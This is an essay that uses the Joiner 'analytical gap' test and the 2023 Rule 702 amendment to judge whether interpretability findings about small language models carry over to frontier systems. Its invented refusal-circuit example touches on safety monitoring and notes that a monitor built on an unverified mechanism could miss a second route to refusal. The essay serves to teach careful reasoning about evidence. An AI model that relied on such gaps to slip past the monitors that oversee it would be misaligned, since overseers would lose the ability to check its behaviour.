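# The "analytical gap" test in law and interpretability findings carried from one AI model to another

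## What courts ask of expert evidence and what interpretability research claims

In United States evidence law, an analytical gap is the distance between an expert's data and the opinion the expert draws from them. The Supreme Court held in General Electric v. Joiner (1997) that a judge may exclude the opinion if the gap is too great. The test developed in disputes over chemicals and drugs, but the step it examines, from what someone studied to what they make a claim about, occurs in most sciences. One example is interpretability, the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) research that examines the inside of neural networks to find out how they produce their answers. Interpretability researchers often study networks far smaller than the systems whose safety is in question.

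In an invented example, a researcher downloads a small language model and finds eight components that make it refuse requests for dangerous instructions. When the eight are switched off, the model answers such requests. A year later, a safety report on a frontier system, meaning one of the most capable AI models of its time, cites the finding. The report states that the frontier system refuses dangerous requests by the same mechanism, and that its developer can therefore monitor the mechanism for signs of failure. The small model is the studied model, and the frontier system is the target system. Bridging evidence is evidence that the two are alike in the respects on which the claim depends. The safety report offers none. Its claim may still be true, and the experiment may have been flawless, but nobody ran the experiment on the target system.

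### Expert witnesses and the judge as gatekeeper

An ordinary witness tells a court what he or she saw and heard. An expert witness may also give an opinion that takes specialised knowledge to reach. According to a committee note in the U.S. Code's *Rule 702* (2023), which contains the federal rule on when a court may hear expert testimony, a lay witness with some experience may say that a substance looked like blood, but only an expert may say that bruising around the eyes points to a fractured skull or similar injury. Experts include physicians and physicists, but also bankers and landowners who testify to what land is worth. Knowledge, skill, experience, training or education can each qualify a witness as an expert, so an interpretability researcher would probably qualify without much trouble.

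What the researcher may say in court is a separate matter. Each side in an American lawsuit usually picks and pays its own experts, and jurors seldom know enough to tell a sound method from a bad one. In Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals (1993), the Supreme Court told trial judges to act as gatekeepers and make sure that scientific testimony is reliable and relevant before a jury hears it. Two children with birth defects and their parents had sued the maker of Bendectin, a morning sickness drug. The lower courts had rejected their experts' testimony because scientists did not generally accept the methods behind it, but the Supreme Court held that general acceptance was not the only test. The families lost again when the case went back to the appeals court, which complained that it had only "the experts' qualifications, their conclusions and their assurances of reliability".

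Under Daubert, a judge can consider whether anyone has tested the theory or could test it, whether it has been peer reviewed and published, how often the technique errs, whether standards control its use, and whether the relevant scientists accept it. No single factor is decisive, and judges may add others. In Kumho Tire v. Carmichael (1999), the Court extended the gatekeeping duty to experts of every kind. One of its examples was a perfume tester who can distinguish 140 odours at a sniff.

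The invented refusal study would do well on this checklist. Another laboratory could switch off the same eight components and see whether the refusals stop. Reviewers could read the paper, and someone could count the requests on which the explanation fails. But these checks all test the technique on the model where the researcher used it. The harder question is whether the expert has "unjustifiably extrapolated from an accepted premise to an unfounded conclusion". Courts had asked this in addition to the questions on Daubert's list, and the rulemakers recorded it, citing Joiner, when they revised Rule 702 in 2000.

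According to the committee notes in the U.S. Code, an expert may teach the jury general principles, such as how blood clots or how markets react to company reports, without applying them to the dispute. The testimony must still be reliable and "fit" the facts of the case. A researcher could similarly explain only how refusal works in one small model. Testifying that the frontier system works the same way would be a further opinion that needs its own support.

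### Excluding an opinion and giving it little weight

The judge decides whether evidence is admissible, meaning whether the jury hears it, and the jury decides its weight, meaning how much to believe it. The notes in the U.S. Code illustrate the difference with an expert who has not read every study on a subject. If the judge finds that the studies the expert did read are a sufficient basis for the opinion, the unread studies affect only its weight. The other side can bring them up in cross-examination, and the jury can discount the opinion. If the studies the expert read are not a sufficient basis, the jury should not hear the opinion. The party offering the opinion, called the proponent, must persuade the judge that the basis is sufficient.

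Expert testimony must be reliable to be admitted, which is a lower standard than being correct. A judge may admit two experts who contradict each other, provided both reached their opinions by sound methods, and leave the jury to choose between them. The committee that revised the rule in 2000 reviewed the decisions since Daubert and concluded that judges rejected expert testimony only in exceptional cases.

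Daubert has been of limited help in drawing the line, because it supports both liberal and strict readings. The evidence committee's reporter, the adviser who prepares its drafts, notes this in *The 2023 Amendment to Federal Rule of Evidence 702* (2024). Lawyers who want a liberal rule quote its recommendation of cross-examination for "shaky but admissible" evidence, and lawyers who want a strict one quote its passages on gatekeeping. Many courts read it so liberally that they left to the jury questions that Rule 702 assigns to the judge, and the rulemakers amended the rule in 2023 partly for that reason.

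The reader of a safety report decides both whether to consider a claim, as a judge does, and how much to believe it, as a jury does. A finding about one language model is usually at least weak evidence about another. The refusal study might reasonably give a reader who had no idea how the frontier system refuses a plausible guess. But the imaginary report states the mechanism as a fact and bases a monitoring plan on it.

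### What researchers find inside a network

A language model turns an input into an output by doing a very large amount of arithmetic. Its weights are numbers that are set during training and then stay fixed, so a model with a billion weights is essentially a file of a billion numbers. Its activations are the numbers it computes on the way from a particular input to an output. A question about baking bread and a question about building a bomb run through the same weights but produce different activations. Developers design the training process but do not choose the weights it produces, and Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) observe in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that in almost all cases developers do not understand the resulting mechanisms.

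Most language models are transformers, which have components called attention heads that move information from one position in a text to another. In "Anna dropped the cup because she was tired", a head might carry information from "Anna" to "she". A feature is a property of the input, or of the model's own processing, that the network represents, such as the text being in French or the request being dangerous. The activations at a given point in the network are a list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space with many dimensions. A feature is often a direction in that space, and moving along it corresponds to more or less of the property. A circuit is a set of connected components that carry out an identifiable computation. The eight components in the refusal example would count as a circuit if the researcher could show, for instance, that the first few detect a dangerous request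 and pass a signal to the rest, which steer the output towards "I can't help with that".

In early work, researchers looked for a single feature in each neuron, the smallest unit of the network, but found that some neurons respond to several different kinds of thing. Sharkey and colleagues report that attention heads are often no easier to interpret. A sparse autoencoder, one attempt to get around this problem, is a second network that learns to rewrite the first network's activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Given the activations from a sentence about a Paris bakery, it might switch on the entries for French places and bread and leave tens of thousands of others at zero. The researcher then has to work out what each entry stands for.

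To build a probe, a researcher starts instead from a concept, such as danger. The researcher collects dangerous and harmless requests, records the model's activations for each, and trains a simple classifier to tell the two groups apart. If the classifier succeeds on new requests, the activations contain information about danger. But because probes pick up correlations, this doesn't show that the model uses that information when it refuses a request. Researchers usually test this by altering the activations and observing what the model does.

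In their review of the field, Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network's decision-making as knowing enough about its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical goal with respect to that network. They describe mechanistic interpretability, the part of the field that deals in circuits and features, as the study of how networks generalise. Generalisation here means how one model handles a whole class of problems, including cases it has not met before. A circuit that accounted for every refusal in the studied model would be a general explanation in this sense, but it would not show whether any other model contains the circuit. The practical goals listed in the review, such as monitoring AI systems for signs of dangerous cognition and predicting how they will act in new situations, matter most for the powerful systems people deploy.

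### Why the studied model is usually small or open

The first reason is that all of these methods need a model's weights or activations, which outsiders usually cannot get for a frontier system. Staff at the large AI companies can examine the internals of their own frontier systems, and some do, but university groups mostly work with open models, whose weights anyone can download.

The second is the amount of work involved. GPT-2 small, an open model that OpenAI released in 2019, has 144 attention heads, so a researcher who wants to know which heads work together has 10,296 pairs to consider. GPT-3, released in 2020 and long out of date, has 9,216 heads and more than 42 million pairs. Researchers have better methods than trying every pair, but larger models still take more work.

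Toy models also appeal to researchers because they may be able to explain them completely. A toy model is a very small network trained on an artificial task so that researchers can analyse all of its workings. In one well-known case, a small transformer learned modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, where 9 plus 5 makes 2. People might do such sums with ordinary carrying, but the transformer used a Fourier transform, a technique based on waves, and researchers worked this out only afterwards. They could hope for only a partial account of a frontier system.

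Sharkey and colleagues use the modular addition result to illustrate that two systems can give the same answers by different methods, so findings about one may not carry over to the other. They also cite image recognition networks that have identified elephants by the texture of the hide more than by shape, and fish by the fingers of the anglers holding them. These comparisons are between people and networks, so they do not show that two networks will differ from each other in the same way. Two transformers with similar training have much more in common than either has with a person. The universality hypothesis is the conjecture that different networks trained on similar tasks learn the same features and circuits. If it held for refusal, most of the gap in the invented safety report would close, but a report that relied on it would need evidence that it holds for the mechanism and the models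 at issue.

### AI evidence in the courts so far

Federal rulemakers have been working on AI evidence for three years, but mainly on a different problem: AI output that reaches a jury with no expert to answer for it, such as a facial-recognition match presented by a witness who only ran the software. Proposed Federal Rule 707 would hold such output to the standards of Rule 702. In May 2026 the advisory committee declined to recommend the rule for now and chose to study a redraft (Furman, 2026, *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*). Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) put any version at least three years from taking effect, and Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

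The redraft would still matter to interpretability researchers. It would ordinarily require the proponent to provide an expert who can explain how the AI system reliably produced the evidence, and an interpretability researcher would be an obvious choice. The draft note that Furman attaches also lists "lack of interpretability of the machine's process" among the reasons for distrust. A researcher who relied on a study of a different system to explain the one in the case would be open to the Joiner objection.

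Rule 702 already covers experts who testify in person. In an abstract reproduced in *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem* (Solum, 2026), the law professor Jeffrey Bellin reads the existing rules as requiring experts to show that any AI tools they rely on are reliable. A sparse autoencoder is itself a trained network, so on that reading a researcher who used one would have to defend the tool as well as the conclusion.

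It is unclear how often courts see even the simpler kind of AI evidence. In testimony published for a January hearing (U.S. Courts, 2026), one witness had searched the case law and found no attempt to offer conclusions from generative AI without an expert. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association told the committee that AI evidence without expert testimony is a problem today, especially in criminal cases. Both could be right, because the witness's finding covers only generative AI, which does not include facial recognition. Neither statement is about findings on a network's internals, so neither shows whether any judge has ruled on such findings.

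The remaining sections apply the courtroom test only by analogy, because Rule 702 does not bind a company that publishes a safety report and no judge screens the report before people read it. The analogy suggests four questions about each claim: what the researchers studied, what someone now asserts and about which system, how the two systems differ, and what evidence connects them.

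## General Electric v. Joiner: from injected mice to an electrician's cancer

Robert Joiner became an electrician for the city of Thomasville, Georgia, in 1973, and spent nearly half his working time on electrical transformers, which contained mineral oil as a coolant. To repair a transformer, he reached into the oil with his hands and arms. He dried the core under football-field lights for days at a time, until it smoked. Oil splashed into his eyes, and he swallowed a little. In 1983 the city discovered that some of the oil contained polychlorinated biphenyls (PCBs), synthetic chemicals that Congress had largely banned in 1978 as a danger to health and the environment. Over the next ten years the city tested 2,668 transformers and found PCBs in about half. About one in five had more than 50 parts per million, the threshold for federal regulation.

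Doctors diagnosed Joiner with small-cell lung cancer in 1991, when he was 37. The trial judge wrote in *Joiner v. General Electric Co* (Evans, 1994) that Joiner had smoked for about eight years and had quit a decade earlier. Both his parents had smoked around him, and his mother and an uncle had died of lung cancer. In 1992 he and his wife sued Monsanto, which had made PCBs, and General Electric and Westinghouse, which had sold transformer fluid containing them.

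Joiner's experts accepted that smoking had played a part. One of them, Arthur Frank, explained that lung cancer starts when something such as tobacco smoke "initiates" a cell. The cell does no harm, possibly for years, until another agent "promotes" it. Lung cancer at 37 is extremely rare even among smokers, so Frank thought something other than tobacco had probably promoted Joiner's cancer. Two other doctors, Arnold Schecter and Daniel Teitelbaum, blamed PCBs along with furans and dioxins, related but more toxic chemicals that can form when transformer fluid burns.

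Nobody knew how much of these chemicals had entered Joiner's body. A test of his fat found 0.3 parts per million of PCBs, slightly less than the 0.4 or 0.5 that his own experts gave as the average for North Americans who do not work with PCBs. Schecter answered that the cancer and its treatment had made the test unreliable. Evans thought a jury could settle that dispute, since each side had some evidence about exposure to PCBs. But she excluded the experts' opinion on what had caused the cancer. Joiner had no case without it, so she ruled for the companies before trial.

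She had two reasons. The experts had assumed that the oil contained furans and dioxins, but she found too little evidence that it did. She also held that the studies they cited did not support their opinion even on PCBs alone. Only the second reason reached the Supreme Court.

### The mice and the workers

The animal evidence came from two studies of mice.

| | The mice | Joiner |
|---|---|---|
| Age | Infants, still suckling | Adult |
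| Route | Injection into the abdominal cavity or stomach | Oil on the skin and in the eyes, a little swallowed |
| Amount | Undiluted PCBs, at 50 to 500 milligrams per kilogram of body weight | Oil that generally held 0 to 500 parts per million |
| Earlier exposure | A chemical known to initiate cancer | Cigarette smoke |
| Tumour | Alveologenic adenoma | Small-cell carcinoma |

The mice received a far larger dose than Joiner. To take in 500 milligrams of PCBs per kilogram of body weight from oil at 500 parts per million, a man would have to absorb his own weight in oil. The tumours differed too. The mice had adenomas, which are benign by dictionary definition, but Evans could not check whether these were benign because nobody had filed the mouse studies with the court. She relied on the companies' concession that the mice had developed some kind of lung cancer, though not the small-cell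 kind. The comparison did help Joiner in one respect, because the researchers had initiated the mice before giving them PCBs, much as his experts thought smoking had initiated him.

In the U.S. Supreme Court's *General Electric Co. v. Joiner* (1997), Chief Justice William Rehnquist added that no study had shown PCBs causing cancer in adult mice, and that one expert admitted that none had shown it in any other species. The testimony Evans quoted is weaker. When a lawyer asked Teitelbaum whether he knew of any study in which lung cancer was promoted in a species other than mice, he replied that he didn't think anybody had looked. A lack of studies in other species isn't evidence that PCBs are safe for them, but it hurt Joiner because he had to supply the evidence.

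His experts also cited four studies of people.

Researchers found more lung cancer deaths than expected among former workers who had handled PCBs at an Italian factory that made electrical capacitors. But they wrote that there were "apparently no grounds" for connecting the deaths with the plant. The numbers were small, the increase was not statistically significant, and nobody had suggested such a risk before.

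The second study followed workers at Monsanto's PCB plant in Illinois. Three of the white men had died of lung cancer, compared with an expected 0.94. Chance alone would produce three or more deaths about 7 times in 100, which is above the usual cutoff of 5 in 100 for statistical significance. The researchers did not suggest that PCBs were responsible.

A study of workers at a Norwegian cable factory did find a significant excess of lung cancer deaths, ten against an expected 3.9. But the workers had handled mineral oil, and the researchers never mentioned PCBs. They also warned that their result might not apply to other mineral oils.

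In Japan, people who had eaten contaminated rice oil had a significant excess of lung cancer, but they had swallowed furans as well as PCBs, and the researchers had not allowed for smoking. Teitelbaum himself called the Japanese evidence "suggestive but not convincing".

These objections vary in strength. The Norwegian study provides almost no evidence about PCBs, while the Monsanto study provides weak evidence in Joiner's favor. The Italian researchers' caution is less damaging than the judges made it sound, because a researcher who declines to draw a conclusion from one small study may well draw it from several.

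### "How and why"

The plaintiffs defended the mouse studies by arguing that experts may rely on animal research, which the companies had not denied. Rehnquist wrote that the issue was whether these studies supported these experts' opinions, and that Joiner had never explained "how and why" the experts could extrapolate from them. The ruling therefore still allows experts to rely on animal studies if they can explain how the studies support their opinions.

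Schecter did offer a reason when the companies' lawyers questioned him. He said that health agencies treat animal results as relevant to people, and that human cells have the same parts as animal cells and respond similarly. Both points are true, but they would justify extrapolating to people from any animal study of any chemical at any dose. They gave the judge no reason to think that the effect of a large injection on an infant mouse predicts the effect of diluted PCBs on a grown man's lungs.

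Joiner's lawyers also argued that Daubert had told judges to assess an expert's principles and methods, not the conclusions. They said Evans had accepted that the experts could read studies and had merely disagreed with their conclusions. Rehnquist replied that "conclusions and methodology are not entirely distinct from one another". Experts commonly extrapolate from existing data, he wrote, but a judge need not admit an opinion "connected to existing data only by the ipse dixit of the expert". *Ipse dixit* is Latin for "he himself said it". Rehnquist held that Evans had been entitled to find the "analytical gap" between the studies and the opinion too great.

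An expert finds the studies, checks that the researchers ran them properly, and then moves from their results to an opinion about the plaintiff. If "method" covers only the first two steps, the judge can never examine the third. Lawrence Wallace, a government lawyer who supported the companies, made this point at the U.S. Supreme Court hearing (transcript, *General Electric Company v. Robert K. Joiner, et ux*, 1997). He argued that under that definition, a party could bring any properly conducted study into any case, as long as it found a qualified expert willing to draw the conclusion it wanted.

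The phrase "analytical gap" came from an earlier lawsuit over Bendectin, the morning sickness drug in Daubert. In *Turpin v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals, Inc*, Chief Judge Merritt (1992) considered the case of a girl born with fused joints and with shortened or missing fingers and toes. Her experts relied mainly on animal experiments. In one, researchers gave rabbits an ingredient of the drug at three doses. Defects appeared only at the highest dose, in 40 per cent of litters. Merritt said that animal studies are often the backbone of the evidence on biological hazards, but he found no explanation of why these doses in these animals would show that the drug probably harms the children of women who take it as prescribed. He also cited a textbook's statement that virtually every drug can harm embryos under the right laboratory conditions.

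Most of the girl's experts testified only that Bendectin was "capable of causing" such defects. Merritt pointed out that the girl had to prove the drug probably caused hers, not just that it could have. One doctor did say that the drug had caused her injuries, but he had the same studies as the others and gave no further scientific grounds. Merritt wrote of him, "Personal opinion, not science, is testifying here."

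Turpin was chiefly a ruling on sufficiency, or whether the evidence could support a verdict. In Joiner, the Court used the gap to decide admissibility, or whether a jury should hear the expert at all. The distinction matters because an appeals court decides sufficiency afresh but defers to the trial judge on admissibility. One justice complained at the hearing that the two questions were virtually the same, and that the standard on appeal would therefore depend on which label the trial judge had picked.

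### A ruling about discretion

The Supreme Court had taken the case to settle how closely an appeals court should check a judge who excludes an expert. In *Joiner v. General Elec. Co.* (1996), the Eleventh Circuit had reversed Evans after applying a "particularly stringent" review. It reasoned that the rules of evidence favour letting experts testify, so a decision to exclude one deserves extra scrutiny. All nine justices rejected this. They held that an appeals court must ask only whether the judge abused her discretion, regardless of whether she admitted or excluded the expert.

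Under that standard, more than one ruling can be acceptable. At the hearing, Rehnquist asked the companies' lawyer whether two trial judges could reach opposite conclusions on the same evidence and both be upheld. The lawyer said they could, though not on evidence as poor as this. Joiner therefore establishes only that a reasonable judge could find this gap too great. Justice John Paul Stevens emphasised that the Court had not said admitting the testimony would have been wrong.

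The lawsuit continued after the ruling. The appeals court had also found enough evidence for a jury to consider whether Joiner had been exposed to furans and dioxins, and the companies had not challenged that finding. The Eleventh Circuit's *Joiner v. General Electric Company* (1998) sent the case back to the trial court with the questions about furans and dioxins still open.

Justice Stephen Breyer joined the majority but wrote separately, acknowledging that judges have to act as gatekeepers of expert testimony even though they are not scientists, which makes the job difficult. He thought this role was especially important in cases about chemicals, because the threat of liability can drive a product off the market and should fall on "the right substances". He recommended that judges question experts before trial, hire specially trained clerks and appoint independent experts. The New England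 Journal of Medicine had filed a brief suggesting that scientific organisations could recommend suitable people.

Stevens agreed with his colleagues about the standard of review but not about how they had applied it. He would have left applying it to the appeals court, partly because the record was thin. Joiner's experts had relied on at least thirteen researchers' work, yet only one study was in the record, and Evans had seen most of the others only in excerpts chosen by the lawyers. Stevens also objected to the reasoning, because the experts had used a "weight of the evidence" method and had never claimed that any single study proved their case. In this method, a scientist considers all the studies together, as the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) does when it assesses cancer risks. Stevens thought an expert could reasonably combine the Italian and Monsanto studies with others and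 infer that PCBs promote lung cancer. He saw no reason to keep a conclusion from a jury if qualified people had reached it by an acceptable method.

### Objections to the test

The fullest early criticism came in *From Barefoot to Daubert to Joiner*, a 1998 law review article by Gottesman, who had argued Joiner's side in the Supreme Court. His arguments deserve an answer, although he had just lost the case and describes Joiner's exposure as "massive", which the transformer tests do not support.

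Gottesman objects first that judges are deciding scientific questions. He asks why anyone should think the judge is more likely to be right than an honest expert, who knows the opposing views, understands them better than the judge does, and has rejected them. He suspects that judges really use the test to exclude experts they believe are lying, though deciding whether a witness is lying is the jury's job. The arrangement also favours defendants, because a plaintiff has to persuade the judge and then the jury, while a defendant can win by persuading the judge alone.

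Merritt had already given part of the reply in Turpin. Each side pays its own experts, and jurors may not notice when an expert exaggerates. A judge can also see that an expert has not explained a step without knowing whether the conclusion is true. This works less well when the expert does give reasons but the judge finds them weak, because the judge then has to evaluate them. Independent experts would help, but Gottesman doubts that they would be neutral, since many scientists depend on industry for research money and others work with the agencies that favour the weight-of-the-evidence method.

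Stevens and Gottesman both complain that the trial judge rejected the studies one at a time. At the hearing, Gottesman said the judge had also ignored evidence that PCBs collect in the lungs and that similar chemicals are associated with lung cancer. This evidence might have helped explain why a result in mice should apply to Joiner. The majority answered briefly that the judge could reasonably find the studies insufficient "whether individually or in combination". But Rehnquist's opinion discusses them only individually and doesn't explain why they fail in combination.

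This seems to be the strongest objection, although it doesn't justify relying on every study. Two small studies that both find more deaths than expected can be convincing together when neither is convincing alone, so the Italian and Monsanto results do support each other. The Norwegian study adds nothing, because it didn't concern PCBs, and no number of similar mouse experiments would show what happens at a low dose. Whoever combines the evidence has to say which weakness each piece makes up for. Teitelbaum said he had to "put them all together in my mind", which is an honest description of expert judgement but gives nobody else a way to check it. One justice worried that the method would always pass if the expert only had to say he had considered everything. Gottesman answered that the other side could bring scientific evidence that the step was impermissible. That would make the opponent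 disprove the connection, whereas Rule 702, as amended in 2023, expressly puts the burden on the proponent.

The test also doesn't specify how large a gap is "too great". When the justices pressed Wallace for a threshold, asking whether a risk of one in a thousand would be enough and one in 100,000 would not, he said it depended on the context. He said a lower threshold would have been appropriate if Joiner had not smoked and had no family history of cancer. Gottesman predicted that judges would reach opposite results on the same science and that plaintiffs would shop for sympathetic courts.

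Like many legal standards, such as "reasonable care", the test has no numerical threshold, and judges apply it to different evidence in different cases. But in lawsuits over chemicals, the same experts often submit the same statements in case after case, because whether a chemical can cause a disease does not depend on who is suing. If one judge admits a statement and another excludes it, the facts cannot explain the difference. The same problem arises when the test is used in another field. Readers can use it to decide where to look for a missing reason, but two careful readers may still disagree about whether the reason they find is good enough.

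### What later research found about PCBs

In 2013 the International Agency for Research on Cancer, part of the World Health Organization, classified PCBs as carcinogenic to humans, its highest category. It relied mainly on studies linking PCBs to melanoma, a skin cancer, and found more limited evidence for breast cancer and non-Hodgkin lymphoma.

In 1997 the judges decided only that particular studies did not support a particular opinion, which could be true even if PCBs cause cancer. The classification is therefore consistent with the decision, but it does not vindicate Joiner's experts. They had testified about small-cell lung cancer in a man who had smoked, and melanoma is a different disease, so the classification does not establish whether PCBs had anything to do with his illness.

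### Four questions to ask of other claims

The dispute lets us ask more precise questions when we assess a claim about an AI system, and it adds a question about narrower claims. We can apply all four questions to the invented safety report about refusals.

The claims "PCBs cause cancer", "PCBs promote small-cell lung cancer" and "PCBs promoted Joiner's lung cancer" need different evidence, and the experts' studies came closest to supporting the first, the least specific. The safety report also contains three claims: that the frontier system has a similar mechanism, that this mechanism produces the system's refusals, and that monitoring the mechanism would reveal failures. The third could be false even if the first two were true, for instance if the system had a second way of refusing.

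Mice and electricians differ in many ways, but most of the differences have no bearing on whether PCBs promoted Joiner's cancer. Dose mattered because Joiner's exposure was low and the researchers had seen tumours at high doses. The type of tumour would have mattered less if the experts had shown that PCBs promote any initiated lung cell, whatever cancer it forms. In the AI example, a difference in size alone gives little reason to doubt that a finding carries over. There is more reason for doubt if larger models tend to spread refusal over more components, or if the developer trained the frontier system to refuse in a different way.

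**What bridging evidence is offered?** Schecter's remark that human and animal cells have the same parts is like saying that both models are transformers. Both statements are true and make the claims they support somewhat more plausible, but they apply equally to findings that carry over and findings that don't. Better evidence would be about refusal itself. The developer could look for corresponding components in the frontier system and switch them off, or outside researchers could repeat the experiment on a series of increasingly large models.

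The evidence in both cases supports a narrower claim. The mouse studies were reasonable grounds for saying that concentrated PCBs can promote lung tumours in infant mice, and for testing other animals, which Teitelbaum expected researchers to do. The refusal study supports a claim about the small model and gives the developer a good reason to look for the same components in the frontier system. But narrowing a claim can make it useless for its purpose, as happened in Turpin, where the experts would say only that Bendectin was capable of causing birth defects. If the developer claims only that "the frontier system may refuse in this way", the evidence supports the claim, but the claim doesn't justify relying on the monitor.

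## The 2023 amendment to Rule 702: who must justify the step

Joiner allowed trial judges to exclude an opinion that went too far beyond its data, but did not require them to. Rule 702 determines which side loses when the judge cannot tell whether the data support the opinion. The Supreme Court (2023) sent the current version to Congress in April 2023, and it took effect on 1 December.

### Four requirements and two changes

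A qualified expert may testify if the proponent persuades the judge that each of four things is more likely true than not:

- (a) The expert's specialised knowledge will help the jury understand the evidence or decide a disputed fact.
- (b) The testimony rests on enough facts or data.
- (c) Reliable principles and methods produced the testimony.
- (d) The opinion reflects a reliable application of those principles and methods to the case.

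The original rule of 1975 required only a qualified expert whose knowledge would help the jury. The Supreme Court read a reliability requirement into it in Daubert, and the rulemakers added (b), (c) and (d) in 2000. They expected the proponent to carry the burden on all of these points but did not write this into the rule. The committee's reporter recounts in *The 2023 Amendment to Federal Rule of Evidence 702* that the standard of proof was hard to find. It appears in a footnote in Daubert but not in Rule 104(a), under which the judge decides whether evidence is admissible. Many judges in effect applied the looser standard of Rule 104(b), which lets the jury hear evidence if jurors could reasonably find the fact that the evidence depends on.

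The first change of 2023 put the burden and the standard into the text of Rule 702. Suppose a judge were ruling on the refusal claim in the invented safety report. Under the looser standard, the judge would ask whether a jury could reasonably find that data from the small model are enough to support an opinion about the frontier system. Under Rule 702, the judge must be persuaded that the data are enough. If the arguments on each side were equally good, the judge would admit the opinion under the looser standard but exclude it under Rule 702.

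The committee's first draft used the traditional phrase "preponderance of the evidence". Many of the more than 500 comments attacked that phrase. Some commenters feared it would limit judges to considering admissible evidence, and others feared it would move fact-finding from the jury to the judge. The committee disagreed with both groups but switched to "more likely than not", which means the same thing. It also added "to the court" because supporters of the amendment wanted the text to make clear that the judge decides.

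The second change concerns requirement (d). The old text required that "the expert has reliably applied the principles and methods", while the new text applies the requirement to the opinion. The reporter admits that this change is subtle. The change began with a telephone call in 2016 from Eric Lander, who was helping to run a review of forensic science for the President's advisers. He wanted the committee to publish standards for forensic experts, and when he learned that it could issue notes only alongside an amendment, he asked whether it could "change a comma". The reporter later drafted an outright ban on overstated conclusions, and gave the committee a digest suggesting that forensic experts had overstated theirs in about a quarter of reported federal criminal cases. The new wording of (d) was a compromise, because the Justice Department opposed the ban and some members worried that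 lawyers would fight over every adverb, for example whether an accident expert could say that a driver had "definitely" caused a crash.

In its report to the senior rules committee, the evidence committee tied this wording to Joiner, where the Court held that a judge may examine an expert's conclusion as well as the method. The committee explained in its official note that jurors may lack the knowledge to judge a scientific method and, for the same reason, may be unable to tell when a conclusion goes further than the method allows. A juror who has never heard of a sparse autoencoder has little chance of knowing whether a result from a small model applies to a large one. The committee added that judges need not "nitpick" an expert's wording or insist on perfection.

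The amendment left the note from 2000 in place. One factor in that note, which cites Joiner, is whether an expert has "unjustifiably extrapolated". The word "unjustifiably" implies that an expert can justify some extrapolations, so a judge applying this factor should look for a justification. The 2023 text makes clear that the proponent has to supply it. Another factor in the note is whether the expert has accounted for obvious alternative explanations.

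### Proving an opinion reliable

The "more likely than not" standard applies to the four requirements and not to the opinion itself, so a judge may have to admit an opinion that he or she thinks is probably wrong.

A judge may also have to exclude an opinion that could well be right, as happened in the Ninth Circuit's *Engilis v. Monsanto Company* (2025). Peter Engilis had sprayed the weedkiller Roundup at his homes in Florida for 25 years and developed a blood cancer. His expert, the oncologist Andrew Schneider, used an accepted method of listing possible causes and eliminating those that did not fit. He eliminated obesity because a "fact sheet" listed Engilis as negative for it. Monsanto's lawyer produced medical records showing a body mass index of 32.9 in 2000 and 33 in 2014, both above the usual threshold of 30 for obesity. Schneider replied that the distribution of fat matters more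 than the index, but he had never met Engilis or seen a photograph of him, and he conceded he could not say whether Engilis was obese.

He then argued that obesity does not cause this kind of cancer anyway, because in 34 years of practice he had seen both fat and thin people get it. He also mentioned an article he had found on Google the night before the hearing, which reportedly covered forty studies, only three of which showed a link. None of this was in his written report.

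The trial judge excluded the opinion, and the Ninth Circuit agreed, although Schneider may have been right that obesity had played no part. The appeals judges wrote that the critical question was what evidence Schneider had considered, and what he had concluded from it, when he formed the opinion in his report, not whether Engilis was actually obese.

The court did not require Schneider to rule out every other cause. An expert can say that a cause remains possible, but must give scientific reasons for rejecting one. The court also did not dismiss clinical experience, which may be essential for a rare, little-studied disease. But Schneider had not described his experience in any detail, and there was a large literature on this disease.

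### Acetaminophen in pregnancy

In July 2026, two federal appeals courts reviewed trial judges' decisions to exclude experts and reached different results. Most federal appeals courts cover a region called a circuit, and one court's decisions do not bind the others.

In *Rutledge v. Walgreen Co* (2026), families claimed that taking acetaminophen, the painkiller in Tylenol, during pregnancy had caused autism or attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) in their children. The trial judge, Denise Cote, excluded all five of their experts, which ended about 550 lawsuits. The Second Circuit held that she had been wrong to exclude three of them. It emphasised that it was not deciding whether the drug causes either condition.

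The families relied mainly on Andrea Baccarelli, the dean of Harvard's school of public health. He used the Bradford Hill criteria, which epidemiologists use to judge whether an association is causal. The criteria include whether different researchers keep finding the association and whether risk rises with exposure. Cote objected that he had analysed autism and ADHD together, and that the researchers in the underlying studies had not recorded the doses women took. The Second Circuit answered that other scientists, the Food and Drug Administration and the staff of Johnson & Johnson, one of the defendants, had all grouped such conditions. Researchers in this area also routinely use the number of days a woman took the drug as a substitute for the dose. The judges reasoned that a court can ask experts to be as rigorous as they would be in their ordinary work, but that Cote had asked for more.

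The judges also addressed the strongest objection to Joiner, that judges reject studies one at a time. They wrote that a study too limited to prove causation can still be "a reliable link in a chain" if other studies address its limitations. For example, researchers who measured acetaminophen in newborns' first stools, which avoids relying on mothers' memories, found more than twice the risk of ADHD among exposed children, but they had not controlled for genetics. Baccarelli explained why he thought other factors were unlikely to account for so large an effect, and he discussed genetics separately using other studies. Readers can disagree with him, but they can see how he combined the evidence, whereas one expert in Joiner said only that he had put it together in his mind.

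Brandon Pearson, a toxicologist at Columbia University, took the step most like the one in Joiner. He relied chiefly on animal experiments to argue that acetaminophen disrupts the developing brain, which would make a link with autism and ADHD biologically plausible. But the drug seemed to increase a behaviour in some animals and reduce it in others, and Cote thought Pearson was saying that this inconsistency didn't matter. The Second Circuit admitted it "seems counterintuitive" that less hyperactive rodents could be evidence about more hyperactive children. But it accepted his point that a change in either direction shows the drug affects development, and he had cited published guidance on interpreting variable results.

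Pearson had also addressed the evidence against his view. Of eight laboratory studies, five found that acetaminophen was toxic to nerve cells and three did not. He discounted each of the three for a different reason. In one, the researchers had not tested the substances that the body makes from acetaminophen. In another, they had dosed rat brain cells on the third day, although such cells do not mature until at least the seventh. In the last, they had used acetaminophen as a supposedly harmless comparison, at a dose too low to have an effect.

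Another toxicologist could check all of these reasons, which makes them much better than the remark in Joiner that human and animal cells have the same parts. Pearson also claimed less than Joiner's experts. He argued only that the link was plausible, and relied on the studies of people for evidence that it was real. But the judges did not compare the rodents' doses with those pregnant women take, although dose had been one of the main problems with the mice in Joiner. A change in either direction is also better evidence that the drug does something to the brain than that it causes ADHD.

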